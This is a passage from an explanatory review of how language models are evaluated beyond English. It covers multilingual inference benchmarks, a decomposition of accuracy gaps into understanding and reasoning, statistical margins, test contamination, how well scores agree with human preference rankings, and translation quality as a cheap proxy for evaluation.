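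Gemma also answered each step as a separate question. On Chinese questions with documents in mixed languages, it got the first step wrong in 33% of the cases where it had answered the full question correctly, compared with 16% when everything was in Chinese. For example, it could find the position without being able to name the actress. The first document still affected the answer, so the model was combining the documents in some way that didn't require answering each step in turn.

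The opposite failure, getting both steps right but the whole question wrong, made up 5% to 11% of the wrong answers when languages were mixed and 3% to 18% when they weren't. Its share was higher without mixing in four of the five question languages. So by this measure, joining two facts was no harder for Gemma when they came in different languages.

### Reading the question or reasoning about it

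A model that does worse in Swahili may misread the question, or it may read it correctly and then reason badly. Kang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by beginning the model's chain of thought with a sentence stating its understanding of the question, followed by the original English text.

| Qwen3-4B accuracy (%) | English | German | Thai | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
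| PolyMath, low level | 96.5 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 29.3 |
| Low level, with English question | 95.2 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| PolyMath, high level | 53.9 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 28.8 |
| High level, with English question | 54.9 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |

To divide up the gap, they measured the effect of the English question and the effect of taking the answer from the chain of thought, each with and without the other, and averaged. In Swahili at the low level, taking the answer from the chain gave 31.7%, and doing both gave 90.1%:

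Total gap = 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2
Understanding = [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] / 2 = 58.55
Writing the answer = [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] / 2 = 2.25
Reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Understanding accounts for 87% of the Swahili gap. Reasoning is simply what is left over.

Using the English original also avoids any errors in the Swahili translation, and Hämmerl and colleagues did find translation errors in PolyMath. A further experiment by Kang and colleagues mostly answers this objection. Qwen3-4B scored 85.3% on Swahili questions that GPT-4.1 had translated into English, so the Swahili text contained nearly everything the model needed. Kang and colleagues also trained a detector to spot questions the model had misunderstood. Translating only the questions it flagged, about a fifth of the total, raised average accuracy over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4%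 from translating every question.

Hämmerl and colleagues found much smaller benefits. Translating questions back into a high-resource language, or asking for an English chain of thought, rarely helped consistently. Their translation system may have been weaker, and their 2,000-token limit would stop a model from finishing a hard problem even when it had interpreted the question correctly.

The more serious limitation of Kang and colleagues' design is that Qwen3-4B reasons in English even when the question is in Swahili, so the experiment can show that the model misreads Swahili but not how well it would reason in Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues could make both comparisons with the models they trained, because they also tested each native model on the English versions of the questions. Each model still reasoned in its own language, so only the language of the question changed.

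| Accuracy (%) | Both in the language | English question only | English chain only | Both in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, five tests | 72.4 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| Chinese, five tests | 70.8 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| Swahili, five tests | 67.0 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| French, AIME | 55.7 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Chinese, AIME | 53.9 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| Swahili, AIME | 47.7 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 62.9 |

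On the five-test average, an English question raises the Swahili model's score by 5.4 points and an English reasoning chain raises it by 3.5. Most of the gain from the English question comes from the general-knowledge questions, where it is 17 points. On competition mathematics, the English chain helps more, adding 12 points compared with 4 for the English question. In French, the chain helps more on both measures.

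Both explanations of the gap are therefore right, but for different models. A model that reasons in English loses accuracy mainly by misunderstanding questions, especially in languages with little text. A model that has to reason in Swahili also misunderstands questions, but on long, hard problems it loses more accuracy by reasoning less well in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues found that the same chain of thought led to different accuracy depending on the language of the question, so the question's language still has an effect after the reasoning is done.

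### Reasoning that the user can read

The main argument against having a model reason in English, even if it scores a few points higher that way, is that a Swahili speaker who reads no English can't check its chain of thought. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) add in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that this matters most in areas such as medicine, and that translating a question into English may lose part of what the user meant.

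A model with 3.35 billion parameters was trained to reason in 45 languages, using a large body of English reasoning and only about 5,000 translated examples for most of the other languages. It reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which it had seen no reasoning examples. Adding training languages helped the languages left out, as did ordinary multilingual instructions without reasoning, which are much cheaper to collect. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) reports a similar result for its own training method, which did only slightly worse with translations into a single language, even one with little text, than with translations into ten.

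Reading a model's chain of thought helps in checking its answer only if the answer depends on the chain. Zhao and colleagues tested this dependence by cutting chains short or inserting errors and seeing whether the answer changed. Answers depended on the chain more in other languages than in English, but less in larger models than in smaller ones.

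## How the benchmarks are used to judge models beyond English

Most people who choose a model for Swahili or Urdu speakers look up a published score, often a single number covering every language except English. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that models are still much less capable and less safe outside a small group of dominant languages, so a misleading score can do harm.

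### From one test to a suite

Two benchmarks published in 2020 combine XNLI's items with other tests. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) has nine tasks in 40 languages, including paraphrase detection, grammatical tagging, question answering and finding a sentence's translation among many candidates. It uses zero-shot transfer from English and averages a model's results over the nine tasks. *XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) has eleven tasks in 19 languages, also with training data only in English.

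Hu and colleagues count a language as covered if it appears in at least one task, so coverage can be thin. XNLI includes only fifteen of the 40 languages, and most of the others appear only in the two tagging tasks and one translation search task. In XGLUE, Swahili appears only in XNLI, so the suite's assessment of a model's Swahili depends entirely on XNLI's Swahili items.

Hu and colleagues machine-translated XNLI's English items into those of the 40 languages that lacked human translations. They first checked the method on languages that had human translations, where mBERT scored 2.4 points higher on the machine-translated items. They took this to mean that testing on machine translations overestimates accuracy. They may be right, but Agrawal and colleagues' relabelling suggests that errors in the human translations explain part of the difference.

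A suite's average can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with inference. Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021), in *XTREME-R*, a revised suite with ten tasks and 50 languages, report that average XTREME scores had risen from 55.8 to 81.4 by April 2021. Scores on the two translation-search tasks had risen from 47.7 to 92.7, while question answering and tagging had barely improved. With nine equally weighted tasks, the search tasks alone add

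2 × (92.7 − 47.7) / 9 = 10 points

to the average. Ruder and colleagues therefore argue against ranking models by one figure. Their leaderboard breaks results down by task and language, and it requires entrants to state their model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

XNLI contains the same items in every language, so a model's answers can be compared item by item. Hu and colleagues found that when mBERT was right about an English item, it was right about the translation 71.8% of the time. When it was wrong in English, it did no better than guessing on the translation. If success in one language were unrelated to success in another, both figures would be about 65%, mBERT's overall accuracy. mBERT therefore tends to fail on the same items in different languages. This is consistent with it using the same procedure across languages, although some items are harder in every language.

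### What developers publish

Papers on encoders such as XLM-R usually list XNLI scores for all fifteen languages. Developers of large language models seem to have switched to knowledge tests, and they differ in how much they publish about each language.

In 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to build tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba for the GPT-4o system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. It published the results for each language separately. On one test with about 500 questions per language, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 6.1% in Amharic. Its average over English and the five African languages is 38.1%, more than ten points away from its score in any of them.

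Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and about two of them cover multilingual performance. Anthropic states that the model's output quality varies by language. It used two multilingual tests: GMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, and MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. Both mainly measure what a model knows, so a Swahili speaker can learn little from them about how well it draws inferences from a Swahili text.

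### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model is right on 80% of XNLI's 5,010 test items in one language. On another 5,010 items of the same kind, it would score slightly differently. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,010) ≈ 0.0057

About 95% of such samples would give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 1.1 points either way. Smaller tests have much wider margins.

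| Test | Items per language | 95% margin at 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, test set | 5,010 | 1.1 |
| XNLI, development set | 2,490 | 1.6 |
| AfriXNLI | 600 | 3.2 |
| XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test in XTREME-R | 500 | 3.5 |
| MGSM | 250 | 5.0 |

The margin for XNLI is a little too small, because the items come in groups of three that share a premise, so they aren't fully independent. The margin also ignores differences between training runs. When Artetxe and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the fifteen-language average ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 points.

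When two models take the same test, only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these items make up 10% of the XNLI test, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.9 points, and if they make up 20%, it is about 1.2. A lead of half a point in one language therefore usually means little.

### Equal averages, different languages

Artetxe and colleagues list two versions of XLM-R that both average 82.4% on XNLI. Conneau and colleagues trained the first on MultiNLI machine-translated into XNLI's other languages, and Artetxe and colleagues trained the second only on a Finnish machine translation of MultiNLI.

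| XNLI test accuracy (%) | Average of 15 | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on translations into all languages | 82.4 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| Trained on Finnish | 82.4 | 88.8 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 75.9 | 76.7 |

The second model scores 2.4 points higher in Urdu, a larger gap than chance would usually produce, and the first scores 1.5 points higher in Chinese. The second is therefore probably the better choice for Urdu speakers and the first for Chinese speakers, which the average score doesn't show.

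Each language counts for a fifteenth of the XNLI average, so a model could lose 15 points in Swahili and only one point overall. Seven of the fifteen languages are European, and XLM-R does well in most of them. Publishing the lowest score beside the average would help show how far a model's weakest language lags behind.

### How much room is left

Hu and colleagues give human performance on XNLI as 92.8%, a figure that comes from English MultiNLI and that they apply to the average over all fifteen languages. XLM-R scored 79.2% in their tests, so it seems it could still improve by more than 13 points.

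The result is very different when the model is compared with people who relabelled XNLI's own items. The French annotators worked for Conneau and colleagues, and the Hindi and Urdu annotators worked for Agrawal and colleagues.

| | French | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' agreement with the official label (%) | 83 | 66.5 | 60 |
| XLM-R's test accuracy (%) | 84.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |

By this measure, XLM-R has no room to improve in any of the three languages. Neither measure is good. The 92.8% figure is valid only if every translation preserved its label, and XLM-R may be beating the annotators partly because it has learned MultiNLI's labelling habits. A new model could therefore score higher on Urdu without reading it any better.

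A fairer comparison gives people and models the same items. Keinan and Tsarfaty did this with 315 pairs from their Hebrew corpus. The two annotators matched 82.9% and 89.1% of the labels, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched 79.9% and GPT-5.4 mini matched 73.7%. Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that models still have room to improve on the test. But with 315 items, the margin of error is about four points, so Flash-Lite's score is hard to distinguish from the lower-scoring annotator's. Both models are also small versions of larger ones that may do better.

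### Choosing a model by its English score

Fine-tuning produces several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers must pick one to test. Hu and colleagues ask XTREME's users to tune only on English validation data, in keeping with zero-shot transfer. Liang and colleagues pick the checkpoint with the best average over the development sets of all languages, as Conneau and colleagues did for XLM-R. XLM-R averages 79.2% on XNLI in XTREME and 80.9% in Conneau and colleagues' paper. The selection rule may explain some of the difference, but other training settings may also have differed.

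Judging models by their accuracy on English development data is risky. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, found that this accuracy often had no relation to accuracy in the target language, and sometimes a negative one, both on XNLI and on a test of sorting news documents by topic. Accuracy in the target language also varied greatly between checkpoints of one run and between runs. On the news test, mBERT results published in four papers differed by as much as 17 points.

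In an invented example, two checkpoints might score 82.1% and 82.3% in English but 54% and 48% in Swahili. Picking the one with the higher English score would lower the Swahili result by six points. In another research team's run, the English scores might happen to favor the checkpoint that is better in Swahili. The two papers would then report different results for the same model, even though neither team had made a mistake.

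Keung and colleagues recommend that researchers keep fine-tuning on English but also report an oracle score, using the checkpoint that does best on the target language's development set. This gives an upper bound that varies less from paper to paper. However, the score isn't strictly zero-shot, and it can't be computed for languages without a development set, where zero-shot transfer matters most.

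### Test items in the training data

XNLI's items and labels have been on the web for years, so a model may have been trained on them. Testing in another language doesn't solve this. Ogunade's released NLI models were trained on XNLI items whose translations appear in AfriXNLI. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which contamination in one language carried over into others.

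Some leaks are harmless, and researchers can work out their size. Thellmann and colleagues found one in the translated HellaSwag test, where the model sees ten worked examples before each question. The examples came from a pool of 99 questions that were also among the roughly 10,000 test questions. A test question has about a 1% chance of being in the pool, and a question in the pool has about a 10% chance of being drawn as one of its own examples:

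0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Only about one question in a thousand would appear together with its own answer, which inflates the score by at most 0.08 points. Thellmann and colleagues decided not to rerun the models. Leaks through pretraining are harder to measure because most developers don't disclose their training text.

### Agreement with human judgements

Wu and colleagues started from 370,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2024 and kept 2,024 that contained multilingual tests. English was the most common language, even though they excluded tests that were only in English. Of the tests, 61.4% used text written in the original language and 13.2% used human translations. About two thirds required the model to choose a label or an answer, and fewer than a quarter required it to write. By contrast, writing was the largest category in the chatbot requests they sampled from users in six languages,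 at 30% to 45%.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether scores predict which models people prefer. They ranked 30 models by their scores on translated tests and by their results on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. For Chinese, they added CMMLU, which consists of questions from real Chinese exams.

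| Agreement with human rankings (ρ) | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Global MMLU | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| ARC (science questions), machine-translated | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| CMMLU, written in Chinese | 0.68 | – | – | – | – |

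Wu and colleagues conclude that localized tests match human judgement better than translated ones, at 0.68 against 0.47. The direction is plausible, but the comparison involves one test in one language. With 30 models, the rough 95% intervals are also wide, running from 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and from 0.1 to 0.7 for the translated MMLU. In Chinese, two translated tests, ARC and MGSM, matched the human rankings better than the native test did. A test's content seems to matter at least as much as whether its text is translated.

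Wu and colleagues also describe Global MMLU's questions as human-translated, and infer from its slightly higher figures that better translations matter. The improvement over machine translation is less than 0.03 in every language, which is far too small to support that inference.

XNLI's low figures show that a high XNLI score is a poor reason to expect Chinese or French users to like a language model. They don't show that XNLI fails to measure inference, because Arena voters mostly judge open-ended answers, and a model can write a good letter in French without being able to tell a neutral pair from a contradiction.

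### Translation as a cheap substitute

Most languages have no benchmark suite. Of about 7,000 languages, fewer than 30 have comprehensive tests that aren't machine translations, according to Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*. OpenAI's announcement of one of its 2026 models, *GPT-6 Astra*, can be read in Somali, which is not in XNLI, XTREME or XTREME-R.

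Issaka and colleagues propose measuring translation quality instead, because collections of human-translated sentences exist in about 200 languages. The method has three steps.

1. The model translates sentences from English into each language.
2. A program scores each translation against a human one.
3. The researchers check whether the languages with good translations are also those where the model does well on other tests.

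The comparison covered 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For Phi-4, which has 14 billion, the best translation measure had a median correlation of 0.91 with the other tests, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Across all seven measures, the correlation was strong for some tests and weaker for others.

| | AfriMMLU | HellaSwag | Belebele | AfriXNLI | MGSM | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
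| Median correlation with translation quality | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.72 means translation quality accounts for about half of the variation in NLI scores between languages. The measure built for African languages did worst on AfriXNLI, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.37 on two sets of sentences. INCLUDE, the weakest test overall, is meant to assess models in the contexts where each language is used, so translation seems to miss some of what native tests measure.

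Shared source text partly explains some of the strong results. Belebele, a reading test, takes its passages from FLORES-200, one of the collections Issaka and colleagues used to measure translation. When they used sentences from another collection, the correlation between Belebele and BLEU dropped from between 0.86 and 0.89 to 0.69. Some other correlations were calculated from as few as three languages.

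More importantly, these are correlations across languages within a single model. A model trained on a lot of French and little Wolof will both translate and answer questions better in French. Translation quality can therefore help developers find a model's weak languages, but the correlations don't show which of two models reasons better in Wolof. In NLI, a translation that loses a "not" can also turn an entailment into a contradiction, and automatic checks missed many such cases in Wang and Hu's Swahili translations.

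Issaka and colleagues describe translation as only a screening layer for deciding where to run proper tests, and they agree with Wu and colleagues that machine-translated benchmarks have serious problems. Screening could also catch broken tests, and the Lingala part of AfriXNLI, on which GPT-4o scored at chance, is probably one. If a model translates well into a language but scores at chance on its NLI items, researchers should check the test file before concluding that the model can't reason in that language.
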